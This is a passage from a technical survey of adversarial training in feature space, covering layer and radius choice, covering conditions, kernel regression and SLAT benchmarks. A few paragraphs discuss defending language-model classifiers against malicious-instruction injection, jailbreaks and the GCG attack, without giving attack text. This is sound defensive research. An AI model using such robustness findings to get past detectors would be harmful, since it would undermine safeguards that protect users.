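This saving comes from working with vectors instead of words, and the embedding layer already provides all of it. For text, perturbing features therefore takes much less computation than changing words even at this layer, where $1 + Kr$ predicts no saving. However, the resulting vectors may not correspond to any text. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* also tries a compromise that uses only real text. A language model writes up to 21 paraphrases of each malicious instruction, and the encoder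 processes every altered document again. Writing the paraphrases once, before training, limits the computation, but they don't adapt as the classifier changes.

A formula can remove the search altogether if the head is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for logistic regression on pixels, and the same reasoning applies to features. Let the head separate two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, by the score $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the vector of features. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the score by $w \cdot \delta$. Within an $\ell_\infty$ radius of $\epsilon$, the most harmful choice is $\delta = -\epsilon\, y \operatorname{sign}(w)$, which lowers the margin $y(w \cdot h + b)$ by $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. The worst-case loss is therefore

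$$\log\!\Big(1 + \exp\big(-y(w \cdot h + b) + \epsilon\|w\|_1\big)\Big),$$

and training needs no attack steps. A head with several layers generally has no such formula. Kernel methods do have one, because they are linear in a very large set of features, as Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues show in *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025).

Input-space training can sometimes avoid a search too. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (Johnson and Rim, 2026) uses each forward pass to find a few directions in which the network as a whole amplifies changes to the image. Training then penalises the network's response along those directions, which takes as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. On handwritten digits, the method matched 40-step training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's $\ell_2$ length, but fell behind for larger ones.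 Johnson and Rim tested no other images, so the method is so far only a proof of principle.

### Choosing the layer

According to the formula, perturbing later layers takes less computation, because $r$ falls towards the output. But late perturbations give the network less to learn from. A perturbation near the input passes through almost all of the network and acts much like a change to the data. Near the output, the features almost determine the scores, so perturbing them is much like perturbing the scores. Li puts this pattern forward as a conjecture.

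The extreme case is perturbing the digit classifier's ten scores. If each score may change by up to $\epsilon$, the worst perturbation lowers the correct score by $\epsilon$ and raises the other nine by $\epsilon$, whatever the image. Training on it only requires the correct score to exceed the others by an extra $2\epsilon$.

The final hidden layer is hardly better. In the two-class formula, the worst perturbation is $-\epsilon\, y \operatorname{sign}(w)$, which is the same for every image with the same label. With ten classes, it also depends on which wrong digits have high scores, but it still doesn't show which strokes of a particular image mislead the network. The head above the digit classifier's 1,024 units does less than a thousandth of the computation, so 40 attack steps there would bring the total to only 1.03 passes. But those steps would teach the network little beyond a wider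 margin, which fits the underfitting Goodfellow and colleagues saw at this layer in 2014.

The layer that protects best may save little computation. For three language-model classifiers trained on film reviews and attacked with added word pieces, He and colleagues searched over layers and radii. The best settings perturbed layer 4 of 32, layer 8 of 36 and layer 4 of 24, all in the first quarter of the model, where skipping the encoder saves at most a quarter of the computation in each attack step. To improve clean accuracy on images, Li recommends a middle-to-late layer, so the best choice may depend on the aim as well as the type of data.

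The choice of which layers to train also matters. In another experiment, He and colleagues froze a classifier and trained only a small correction to its features at one layer. The GCG attack succeeded much more often when the correction was near the output than when it was in the early or middle layers. They suggest that near the output, the perturbation has already spread through too many layers for a small correction to remove it.

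Some developers avoid choosing a single layer by perturbing several at once. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses four layers, at roughly 20%, 45%, 70% and 90% of a model's depth. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) uses the embedding layer and layers 8, 16 and 24. Gradients have to reach the lowest perturbed layer, so that layer determines how much compute is saved. Starting at 20% of the depth leaves $r$ at about 0.8, and eight steps take roughly 7.4 passes instead of 9. Including the embedding layer removes even that saving.

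### Choosing the radius

A radius for features has no fixed meaning, because the same function can have features of any scale. Take the digit classifier and double the weights and biases of its second convolutional layer. The units in that layer output either zero or a positive sum, so every feature doubles. Then halve the weights of the 1,024-unit layer above, but leave its biases alone. Each of those units now receives the same total as before. The classifier gives the same scores for every possible image and is exactly as easy to fool by altering pixels. Write $\tilde f = 2f$ for the new encoder and $\tilde g(h) = g(h/2)$ for the new head. Then

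$$\tilde g\big(\tilde f(x) + \delta\big) = g\big(f(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\big).$$

A perturbation of the features now has to be twice as large to have the same effect. If the old network tolerated all perturbations up to size 1, the new one tolerates those up to size 2. Multiplying the features by 100 would raise the limit to 100, but neither change makes the network more robust to altered images.

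Radii from different models are therefore not comparable. He and colleagues found that the best $\ell_2$ radii for their three classifiers were 1.0, 1.5 and 0.5. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* uses 2.0 at all four depths of three different models, and *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* uses 6.0. Without knowing the typical size of the features, we can't tell which of these attacks is strongest. Using one radius for several models and depths almost certainly perturbs some layers much more strongly than others, relative to the size of their features.

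Training can make a fixed perturbation radius ineffective by enlarging the features. In the formula for a linear head, the perturbation contributes the term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. If the encoder multiplies the features by $c$ and the head divides $w$ by $c$, the score stays the same, but the term shrinks to $\epsilon\|w\|_1 / c$. Gradient descent can thus lower the adversarial loss just by scaling up the features until the perturbation no longer matters. This explains the growth that Goodfellow and colleagues observed in networks with unbounded units. Weight decay limits the growth, because larger encoder weights incur a larger penalty, but doesn't prevent it.

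One remedy is to normalise the features before perturbing them, for example by dividing the feature vector by its length. Doubling the encoder's output then has no effect, and a radius of 0.1 always means a tenth of the vector's length. The order of the two operations is important. If the normalisation comes after the perturbation, the head receives

$$\frac{h + \delta}{\|h + \delta\|},$$

and the encoder can make $\delta$ negligible by enlarging $h$, without any matching change in the head. Many language models have this arrangement, because each block normalises its own input while the vectors that pass between blocks can grow freely. Standard normalisation layers also multiply the result by learned factors. A perturbation added after those factors is open to the same exploit, so it should go in before them.

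The other remedy is to set the radius in proportion to the size of the features. The malicious-instruction detector does this separately for its two blocks of numbers, one for a sentence on its own and one for the difference the sentence makes to the encoding of the whole document. The two blocks may differ in scale, so a single radius could overwhelm one and barely affect the other. The developers measured the mean absolute value of each block once, over the training set, and then kept both radii fixed. This works because the encoder is frozen. If it were being trained, they would have to measure again as the features changed.

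If the radius is set from the average feature, an encoder that can learn may also evade the perturbation by putting its information in a few large features. If one of 2,048 features is 100 and the rest are zero, the mean is about 0.05, and a radius of 25% of that is 0.012, far too small to disturb the one feature that carries the information. Rules that penalise changes in the features create the opposite incentive, because a network can satisfy them by shrinking all its features. Setting the radius by depth doesn't solve the problem either. Li uses smaller radii at earlier layers because the later layers amplify a perturbation, but in the rescaling example the amplification halves while the depth and the function stay the same.

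### Features have no natural limits

Two properties of pixels help justify a radius. Their values range only from black to white, and an 8-bit image discards any difference smaller than 1/255 of that range. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a classifier should not react to changes below the precision of the data. They allowed much larger changes for handwritten digits, 0.25 per pixel, because nearly every pixel is either ink or background and people can still read the altered digits easily.

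Hidden features lack such limits. Many have no maximum value, and no camera or file format sets the smallest change that matters. As a substitute, Casper and colleagues clip each feature to its range in the current batch. Because this treats features separately, every feature can stay within its usual range while the combination is one that no image would produce.

All adversarial training assumes that a perturbed example keeps the label of the clean example it came from. Nobody labels the perturbed examples, so training reuses the clean labels, which Goodfellow and colleagues compare to a labeller who "copies labels from nearby points". The assumption is weaker when features are perturbed, because there may be no image for a person to look at to check that a 4 is still a 4.

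If the radius is too large, labels can contradict each other. Suppose the features of a certain 4 and a certain 9 are a distance of 3 apart, and the radius is 2. The point halfway between them is within the radius of both, so the head is trained to answer both "4" and "9" for the same features, which it cannot do. Such conflicts begin when the radius exceeds half the distance between the closest examples with different labels. A developer can measure this distance before training. An encoder that is still learning may move the two digits apart, either by separating the classes better or by scaling up all the features.

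A smaller radius avoids direct contradictions between training examples, but the perturbed features may still match an unseen image of another class, or no image at all. If they match no image, they have no correct label, and training on them restricts the head without blocking anything an attacker could send. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) raises a related objection to earlier kernel methods, calling their boundary in feature space "often over-conservative".

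In the malicious-instruction detector, such errors would teach the classifier to flag harmless text, because training perturbs only the malicious examples and keeps the label "malicious" even if the perturbed features land among those of harmless sentences. The detector's developers can limit the damage by giving the perturbed examples less weight in the loss, and they tried weights from 0.1% to 40%.

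## When does robustness to perturbed features protect the inputs?

Feature-space training protects against altered inputs if every permitted change to an input moves the features by no more than the training radius. An attacker who can change only the input then can't give the head features outside the range it was trained on. If some permitted change moves the features further, the training may still help, but protection isn't guaranteed.

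### The covering condition

Let $\epsilon$ be the largest permitted change to the input and $\rho$ the perturbation radius for the features. An altered image changes the features by $d = f(x+\delta) - f(x)$. If $\|d\| \le \rho$ for every permitted $\delta$, the maximum over features already includes every $d$ that the attacker can cause, so

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L\big(g(f(x+\delta)),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|d\| \le \rho} L\big(g(f(x)+d),\, y\big).$$

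This covering condition requires the ball of radius $\rho$ around the clean features to contain the features of every permitted input. When it holds, a small maximum on the right guarantees a small maximum on the left, for the same example and the same weights.

The usual way to check the condition is through the encoder's Lipschitz constant, the greatest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. If that constant is $\Lambda$, then $\|f(x) - f(x')\| \le \Lambda \|x - x'\|$ for all inputs, and a change of size $\epsilon$ moves the features by at most $\Lambda\epsilon$. The ball therefore covers the attack whenever

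$$\Lambda\epsilon \le \rho.$$

A model can be robust to perturbed features and still be vulnerable to small changes in its inputs. In a simple example, an encoder computes one feature from two pixels, $h = 20(x_1 - x_2)$, and the head classifies the left pixel as brighter if $h$ is positive. For pixels of 0.6 and 0.5, $h$ is 2. With a feature radius of 1, the perturbed feature stays between 1 and 3, so no allowed feature perturbation changes the answer. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.1 can swap the two values, which makes $h$ equal to $-2$ and the answer wrong. Changing the pixels by $\epsilon$ in opposite directions moves $h$ by $40\epsilon$, so $\Lambda$ is 40 and the attack moves the feature by 4, four times the radius used in training.

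In this example, the condition guarantees protection only up to $1/40 = 0.025$ per pixel. The answer stays correct until the change reaches 0.05, because the clean feature is farther from the decision boundary than the radius. So the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the developer doubled the features, as in the earlier rescaling example, and kept the radius at 1, the guaranteed change would fall to 0.0125 even though the model would be no easier to fool.

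The constant also depends on the norms. The digit classifier faces changes of up to 0.3 in each of 784 pixels, which can have a combined $\ell_2$ length of $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$. If its encoder at most triples $\ell_2$ distances, the feature radius would need to be 25.2.

For a deep encoder, $\Lambda$ is hard to calculate. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives an upper bound, but it is often far too high because it assumes that one change to the image gets the maximum stretch in every layer. Running PGD on an image to push its features as far as possible gives a lower bound on the movement, because the search may miss the worst image. If $\rho$ lies between the two bounds, the developer doesn't know whether the condition holds.

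Even when the condition is confirmed, the guarantee has limits. As in input-space training, it depends on how well the search finds the worst perturbation. If the encoder learns during training, its Lipschitz constant changes, so the condition has to be checked on the finished encoder. And low worst-case loss on the training examples doesn't ensure low loss on new ones.

### Covering too much

A ball in feature space that is large enough to cover every permitted input usually also covers many points that no input can produce. For example, if an encoder has two features, $h_1 = 20x_1$ and $h_2 = 0.1x_2$, and the attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.05, the first feature can move by 1 but the second by only 0.005. A ball that covers both movements needs a radius just over 1, so it also lets the second feature move by 1, which is 200 times as far as any permitted image can move it.

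Now suppose that two classes differ only in the second pixel, which is 0.2 in one class and 0.8 in the other. The second feature is then 0.02 or 0.08, and no permitted attack can confuse the two. But feature-space training moves this feature by up to 1 in either direction, so the head learns to ignore it. The model can then no longer tell the classes apart, and it gains no protection.

Separate radii for the two features would solve the problem here. They wouldn't if the reachable features lay along a diagonal, where each feature can vary widely but only together with the other. Large networks have many such constraints. The digit classifier turns 784 pixels into 3,136 features, so the features of all possible images form a set of at most 784 dimensions. At least 2,352 independent directions therefore lead to features that no image can produce.

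The same ball can be too small in the directions an attacker can use and too large in the others.

### Kernel regression as an exact case

Ribeiro and colleagues study models for which a formula gives both the worst feature perturbation and the inputs that the ball covers. The task is regression, which means predicting a number, such as an animal's age, instead of a class. The models use a kernel, a function $k(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

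$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\big(-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2\big),$$

which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. A larger $\gamma$ makes it fall faster.

Every kernel corresponds to a feature map $\phi$, which turns an input into a vector such that $k(x,x') = \langle \phi(x), \phi(x') \rangle$, where the angle brackets denote the inner product. The feature map acts as a fixed encoder, and a linear head with weights $w$ makes the prediction, $F(x) = \langle w, \phi(x) \rangle$. For the Gaussian kernel, $\phi(x)$ has infinitely many components, but nobody has to compute them. The trained model is a weighted sum of similarities to the $n$ training examples, and the length of $w$ also follows from the kernel:

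$$F(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i\, k(x_i, x), \qquad \|w\|^2 = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j\, k(x_i, x_j).$$

**The worst perturbation.** The loss is the squared error $(y - F(x))^2$. Add a perturbation $d$ with $\|d\| \le \rho$ to the features and write $r = y - F(x)$ for the clean error. The error becomes $r - \langle w, d \rangle$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so $|\langle w,d\rangle| \le \rho\|w\|$ and

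$$|r - \langle w, d\rangle| \le |r| + \rho\|w\|.$$

The perturbation $d = -\operatorname{sign}(r)\,\rho\, w/\|w\|$ reaches this limit, because it changes the prediction by the full $\rho\|w\|$ in the direction that increases the error. (If $r$ is zero, either direction will do.) The worst squared loss is therefore exactly

$$\max_{\|d\|\le\rho} \big(y - \langle w, \phi(x)+d\rangle\big)^2 = \big(|y - F(x)| + \rho\|w\|\big)^2.$$

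For example, let $y = 1$, $F(x) = 0.7$, $\|w\| = 2$ and $\rho = 0.1$. The clean error is 0.3, so the clean loss is $0.3^2 = 0.09$. The perturbation lowers the prediction by $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$, from 0.7 to 0.5, so the loss rises to $0.5^2 = 0.25$.

As with the linear head in the previous section, the worst perturbation points the same way for every training example, here along $w$, and only its sign varies. Its effect is to penalise large weights, and expanding the square shows how:

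$$r^2 + 2\rho\|w\||r| + \rho^2\|w\|^2.$$

In the example, the three terms are 0.09, 0.12 and 0.04. Kernel ridge regression, the standard method, minimises the average of $r^2$ plus a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$, which correspond to the first and last terms. The middle term is new and penalises large weights more where the error is large.

In *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008) found a related equivalence for a classifier that separates two classes by a wide margin. In one version, the attacker has a single budget to divide among all the training examples. If no linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, the worst total loss equals the ordinary loss plus one penalty on the weights, which is standard regularisation. Ribeiro and colleagues give the attacker the full radius for every example, so the penalty is inside each example's loss.

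**Reweighted ridge regression.** Since a formula has replaced the inner maximisation, only the weights remain to be found. Ribeiro and colleagues reduce this problem to a series of ridge regressions. Write $a = |r|$ and $b = \rho\|w\|$. For positive $a$ and $b$,

$$(a+b)^2 = \min_{0<\eta<1} \left( \frac{a^2}{\eta} + \frac{b^2}{1-\eta} \right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $\eta$ to zero gives $a/\eta = b/(1-\eta)$, hence $\eta = a/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, $\eta$ is 0.6, and the right-hand side is $0.09/0.6 + 0.04/0.4 = 0.25$, which equals $(a+b)^2$. The paper inverts the fraction, giving $\eta = (a+b)/a$, which would make $\eta$ equal to 5/3 and violate the paper's requirement that the two shares add up to 1.

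The right-hand side separates the squared error from the squared weights. With $\eta_i$ held fixed, the problem is a ridge regression in which the squared error of example $i$ is multiplied by $1/\eta_i$, and $\lambda$ is the average of $\rho^2/(1-\eta_i)$. The algorithm starts with equal weights on the examples and solves this regression. It then recomputes each $\eta_i$ from the errors and $\|w\|$, and repeats both steps until the solution converges.

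In the example above, the training example has a weight of $1/0.6 = 1.67$ and adds 0.025 to the average for $\lambda$. If its clean error were 0.02 instead of 0.3, its weight would be 11. The weight grows without limit as the error approaches zero, so Ribeiro and colleagues add a small constant to keep the calculation stable.

They expect the algorithm to finish within a few rounds. But each ridge regression on $n$ training examples requires on the order of $n^3$ operations, so doubling the training set multiplies the work by eight. That is manageable for a few thousand table rows but not for a million photographs, unless the developer approximates the kernel. They mention such approximations but don't test them.

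### Which inputs does the ball cover?

The kernel also gives the distance between the features of two inputs. For the Gaussian kernel, $k(x,x) = 1$, so

$$\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|^2 = k(x,x) + k(x',x') - 2k(x,x') = 2 - 2\exp\!\big(-\gamma\|x-x'\|_2^2\big).$$

The ball covers a changed input if this is at most $\rho^2$. Solving for the size of the change gives

$$\|x-x'\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{2}{2-\rho^2}} \qquad (\rho < \sqrt{2}).$$

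With $\gamma = 1$ and $\rho = 0.1$, the covered radius is 0.071. Ribeiro and colleagues print $\rho$ where this formula has $\rho^2$, because their derivation omits the square on the distance. Their version gives 0.226, which overstates the protection more than threefold. At $\rho = 0.01$, the overstatement is tenfold. The error doesn't affect their general theorem, because it involves only distances between features.

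For small radii, the formula is close to $\rho/\sqrt{2\gamma}$. This matches the Lipschitz condition, because the Gaussian feature map never stretches distances by more than $\sqrt{2\gamma}$. The map is fixed, so its Lipschitz constant can't change during training, unlike that of a neural encoder.

Wu, Hu and Gu (2021), in *Fast and Scalable Adversarial Training of Kernel SVM via Doubly Stochastic Gradients*, instead start from the attack and derive the feature radius. They use a result credited to Xu and colleagues, that to cover input changes up to $c$, the feature radius should be $\sqrt{2k(0) - 2k(c)}$, where $k(c)$ is the kernel's value at distance $c$. For the Gaussian kernel with $\gamma = 1$ and $c = 0.0708$, this gives 0.1, which confirms the formula with the square. For their two-class classifier, the worst-case loss over the ball is again a formula with $\rho\|w\|$ added inside.

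Starting from the attack is more practical, since the developer usually knows which input changes to defend against. It can also show that the required ball is too large. For the handwritten digits and a Gaussian kernel with $\gamma = 0.02$, changes of 0.3 per pixel have an $\ell_2$ length of up to 8.4 and require a feature radius of 1.23. The features of any two images are less than $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ apart, so this radius is more than half the distance between any 4 and any 9, which leads to the contradictory labels described earlier.

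*Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* avoids the ball by treating the prediction as linear around each training example. The penalty is then $\epsilon$ times the size of the prediction's gradient with respect to the input, so it accounts only for directions in which the input can change. However, the approximation is reliable only for small $\epsilon$ and doesn't give a guaranteed upper bound for larger values. The method also makes the model bigger. For two classes of digit images, the solution needs 785 coefficients per training image (one for the kernel and one for each pixel's derivative) instead of a single coefficient. The experiments don't include a kernel model trained in feature space, so they don't measure how much an over-large ball reduces accuracy.

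### The test on abalone

Ribeiro and colleagues tested their method on data from more than 4,000 abalone, a type of sea snail, by predicting each animal's age from eight physical measurements. The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in age that the model explains. A perfect model scores 1, one that always predicts the average age scores 0, and a model worse than that scores below 0. The attacks changed the measurements, not the features.

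| Training | No attack | $\ell_2$ attack, 0.1 | $\ell_\infty$ attack, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 0.57 | 0.26 | −0.16 |
| Input perturbations, $\ell_2$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.14 |
| Input perturbations, $\ell_\infty$ | 0.57 | 0.27 | −0.11 |
| Feature perturbations, $\rho = 0.01$ | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| Feature perturbations, $\rho = 0.1$ | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

Under the $\ell_2$ attack, feature-space training with the smaller radius scored 0.40, and input-space training scored 0.27. Surprisingly, perturbing features protected better against altered inputs than perturbing the inputs did.

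The input-space baseline was probably poorly optimised. It scored almost the same as kernel ridge regression, which had no adversarial training. Training against $\ell_2$ changes raised the score under such changes by only 0.01. The feature-trained model did much better. If both methods used the same kernel, they optimised over the same family of functions, so a true optimum of the input-space problem would have a worst-case training loss no higher than the feature-trained model's. The ranking could reverse on test data, but a gap of 0.13 is large for a dataset with thousands of rows and only eight columns.

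The baseline's training radius may explain part of the gap, since the paper's text gives it as 0.05 and its table as 0.1. But even training at 0.05 should have helped more than this if the optimisation had worked. Ribeiro and colleagues trained the baseline for 300 epochs with Adam, a standard gradient method, and suggest that the feature-space problem is easier to optimise. The test supports that explanation, but it doesn't show that feature perturbations would protect better if both problems were solved equally well.

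The larger feature radius lowered the score on unaltered data from 0.56 to 0.38. Under the $\ell_2$ attack it scored 0.35, compared with 0.40 for the smaller radius. It helped only under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, which is stronger because changes of 0.1 in all eight measurements have an $\ell_2$ length of 0.28.

The covering condition may not explain the good result at $\rho = 0.01$. With a Gaussian kernel, that radius covers $\ell_2$ changes of 0.1 only if $\gamma$ is at most 0.005. In their benchmarks on clean data, Ribeiro and colleagues chose $\gamma$ from 10, 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, and only 0.001 is small enough. With any of the other values, the measured robustness would exceed the theorem's guarantee.

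The differences on four more datasets are in the same direction but mostly smaller. The last three columns give scores under an $\ell_2$ attack of 0.1.

| Dataset (rows) | Clean, $\rho = 0.01$ | Clean, $\rho = 0.1$ | Attacked, $\rho = 0.01$ | Attacked, $\ell_2$ input training | Attacked, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine quality (4,898) | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| US crime (1,994) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
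| Diabetes (442) | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Pollution (60) | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

Training with $\ell_2$ input perturbations did not beat ridge regression under this attack on any of the four datasets, which strengthens the suspicion about the baseline. The difference on the pollution data means little, because that dataset has only 60 rows and the middle half of the resampled scores for $\rho = 0.01$ under attack runs from 0.51 to 0.78. The gap is much larger on the crime data under the $\ell_\infty$ attack, where feature-space training with $\rho = 0.01$ scored 0.43 and both input-trained models scored 0.21.

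These results may not carry over to neural networks, because some kernel models are robust without adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* reports that, on images of handwritten Japanese characters, a Gaussian kernel classifier with ordinary training kept 73.4% accuracy under changes of 40/255 per pixel, while an adversarially trained convolutional network kept 28.0%. But the kernel classifier was less accurate than almost all the other models on clean images. Robustness also depended heavily on the training loss, since Gaussian kernel ridge regression kept only 12.5%.

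### Accuracy on clean data

Ribeiro and colleagues also use feature perturbations as a regulariser, with no attacker in mind. They shrink the radius in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of training examples $n$ grows. The developer needn't know how noisy the data are, which is an advantage over ridge regression. Let $\sigma$ be the size of the noise and $R$ the length of the weights of the true function. Apart from constants and smaller terms, their upper bound on the error is $\sigma R/\sqrt{n}$. For ridge regression with a penalty chosen without knowing the noise, the bound is $(\sigma^2 + R^2)/\sqrt{n}$. With $\sigma = 0.1$ and $R = 2$, the numerators are 0.2 and 4.01. These are worst-case bounds, so the actual errors may differ by much less.

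Developers tune the ridge penalty by trying several values on held-out data, and adversarial training with perturbed features doesn't reliably beat ridge regression tuned this way. On the abalone data, both methods scored 0.57. In simulations with one of the kernels, the two methods improved equally fast with more data when the true function was smooth. When the function wasn't smooth, ten times as much data reduced the error of tuned ridge regression by a factor of about 4.3, but reduced the error of the adversarial method by a factor of only 2.3. The main benefit of the adversarial method is that developers have one less setting to tune.

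### Robustness in several spaces at once

An attack can also be small in one representation of an image and large in another. Awasthi, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Across Representation Spaces*, examined this for pixels and the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. They computed an image's DCT coefficients, perturbed them, and converted the result back to pixels before classifying it. Like perturbing a generator's latent code, this saves no computation. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10, one against $\ell_\infty$ changes to the pixels and the other against $\ell_\infty$ changes to the coefficients.

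| Training | Clean accuracy | Under pixel attack | Under DCT attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel perturbations | 80.24% | 44.02% | 27.30% |
| DCT perturbations | 74.92% | 11.80% | 51.92% |

Each network did poorly against the attack it hadn't trained on, and the covering condition explains why. Suppose an attacker brightens every pixel of a 32-by-32 colour channel by 0.06, the limit that Awasthi and colleagues use for $\ell_\infty$ attacks. With the usual scaling of the transform, this moves the coefficient for average brightness by $1{,}024 \times 0.06 / 32 = 1.92$. This is 32 times the 0.06 limit in DCT space, so training on DCT perturbations doesn't cover it.

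This problem does not arise for $\ell_2$ attacks, because the transform with this scaling preserves $\ell_2$ lengths, so a ball in one space is a ball of the same radius in the other. Consistent with this, a network that Awasthi and colleagues trained on both spaces scored 71.27% on CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_2$ pixel attack and 71.24% under the $\ell_2$ DCT attack.

That network came from a method that trains against six attacks, with three norms in each space. The method picks one attack at random for each batch. Every few epochs, it measures the loss under each attack on held-out images and raises the probability of picking the attacks with high losses. The network's lowest accuracy across the six attacks was 39.13%, compared with 29.99% when training took the attacks in turn. Training took 9.51 hours, compared with 7.66 hours for the $\ell_\infty$ pixel attack alone. The broader protection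 was weaker against each $\ell_\infty$ attack than that of the specialised networks, with accuracy of 39.13% for pixels and 42.27% for DCT coefficients.

Ribeiro and colleagues propose a counterpart for kernels, in which the model adds up predictions from several kernels, each measuring a different kind of similarity. Each kernel has its own feature ball of radius $\rho$, and the worst-case loss again has an explicit formula, with the sum of the weight lengths in place of $\|w\|$. The guarantee covers an altered input only if the change stays within $\rho$ in every kernel's feature space. They suggest the method for data that combine several modalities, but report no experiments with it.

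## How well does it work on images?

Images allow the most direct test because researchers can attack the finished model through its input pixels and compare it with a model trained on perturbed pixels. Park and Lee reported the first clear gain in efficiency in 2021 with single-step latent adversarial training (SLAT). On CIFAR-10, SLAT's robust accuracy is about four percentage points lower than PGD-7's, but SLAT takes little more than a quarter of the time.

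### One step at several layers

SLAT runs each batch through the network twice. The first run, on the clean images, supplies the gradients for the pixels and for the hidden layers together. Write $h_k$ for the features at layer $k$, with $h_0 = x$ for the image itself, and $\eta_k$ for the perturbation radius at that layer. At each chosen layer, SLAT sets

$$\delta_k = \eta_k \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_{h_k} L\big).$$

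In the second run, SLAT adds $\delta_0$ to the image, passes the result forward to the next chosen layer, adds that layer's perturbation and continues to the output. The backward half of this run updates the weights. FGSM training makes the same two runs, so SLAT's only extra work is storing and adding a few more perturbations.

The extra perturbations act as a penalty on gradients. A small perturbation $\delta_k$ changes the loss by approximately $\nabla_{h_k} L \cdot \delta_k$, and to first order the effects of several perturbations add up. Each entry of the gradient meets its own sign in this product, which leaves its absolute value, so the loss in the second run is

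$$L_{\text{perturbed}} \approx L_{\text{clean}} + \sum_k \eta_k \,\big\|\nabla_{h_k} L\big\|_1.$$

For example, if a layer has three features with gradients 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 and the radius is 0.03, the loss rises by $0.03 \times (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.024$. Training on the perturbed features therefore lowers the clean loss together with the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient at every perturbed layer.

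Smaller gradients should also make the loss more linear, which a single-step attack needs. For a perturbation $v$ at layer $k$, the leading error of the linear approximation is proportional to $v^{\top} H v$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives. Park and Lee approximate $H$ by $g g^{\top}$, where $g$ is the gradient at that layer. Then

$$v^{\top} H v \approx (g \cdot v)^2 \le \|v\|_2^2\,\|g\|_2^2 \le \|v\|_2^2\,\|g\|_1^2,$$

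so a small $\ell_1$ norm leaves little room for the loss to bend.

This step of the argument is weak. Under the approximation, $v^{\top} H v$ is a square, so the loss can only bend upwards. But in catastrophic overfitting the loss bends downwards, and FGSM steps past the peak. Plain FGSM also has the first term of the sum, the penalty on the pixel gradients, yet it still collapses. The measurements on trained networks are more convincing. In networks trained with SLAT, the loss rose almost in a straight line along the attack direction, and the gradients at all three perturbed layers were smaller than in networks trained with the competing methods.

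### SLAT under AutoAttack

Park and Lee trained Wide ResNet-28-10, a 28-layer convolutional network with ten times the usual number of channels, on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results of four runs. They perturbed the input and the last layers of two early layer groups, conv1 and conv2. The attacks changed each pixel by up to 8/255.

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the network withstands all four of its attacks. Two are versions of PGD that set their step sizes automatically and maximise different losses. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the network's outputs. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can expose gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead an attacker even though nearby images still fool the network.

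Weaker tests have often overstated robustness. According to *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 and applied it to 49 published defences. All but one had lower robust accuracy than originally reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 defences and 30 points for eight.

| Dataset and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Minutes |
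|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD-7 | 84.86% | 48.65% | 383.2 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM with gradient penalty | 82.88% | 46.22% | 297.9 |
| CIFAR-10, SLAT | 85.91% | 44.62% | 104.6 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 87.42% | 0.00% | 100.5 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD-7 | 59.59% | 26.00% | 392.1 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM with gradient penalty | 58.63% | 24.07% | 240.5 |
| CIFAR-100, SLAT | 59.56% | 23.02% | 101.7 |
| CIFAR-100, FGSM | 61.96% | 0.00% | 99.9 |
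| Tiny-ImageNet, PGD-7 | 48.92% | 18.78% | 3,098.3 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM with gradient penalty | 48.73% | 18.34% | 2,032.2 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SLAT | 48.77% | 16.38% | 785.5 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, FGSM | 36.47% | 6.63% | 779.8 |

SLAT was between 3.7 and 3.9 times as fast as PGD-7 on all three datasets. Under AutoAttack, its accuracy was 4.0 points lower than PGD-7's on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points lower on Tiny-ImageNet. PGD-7 scored much lower on Tiny-ImageNet, however, so the relative loss grew from 8% to 13%. SLAT was also more dependable than an FGSM variant that checks several step sizes for each image. That variant's accuracy under attack was 39.38% on CIFAR-10 but 0.09% on CIFAR-100.

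SLAT is faster than PGD-7 because it takes one step instead of seven. It does not save time by skipping layers, since it also perturbs the input. The hidden perturbations save time only indirectly, by keeping single-step training from collapsing.

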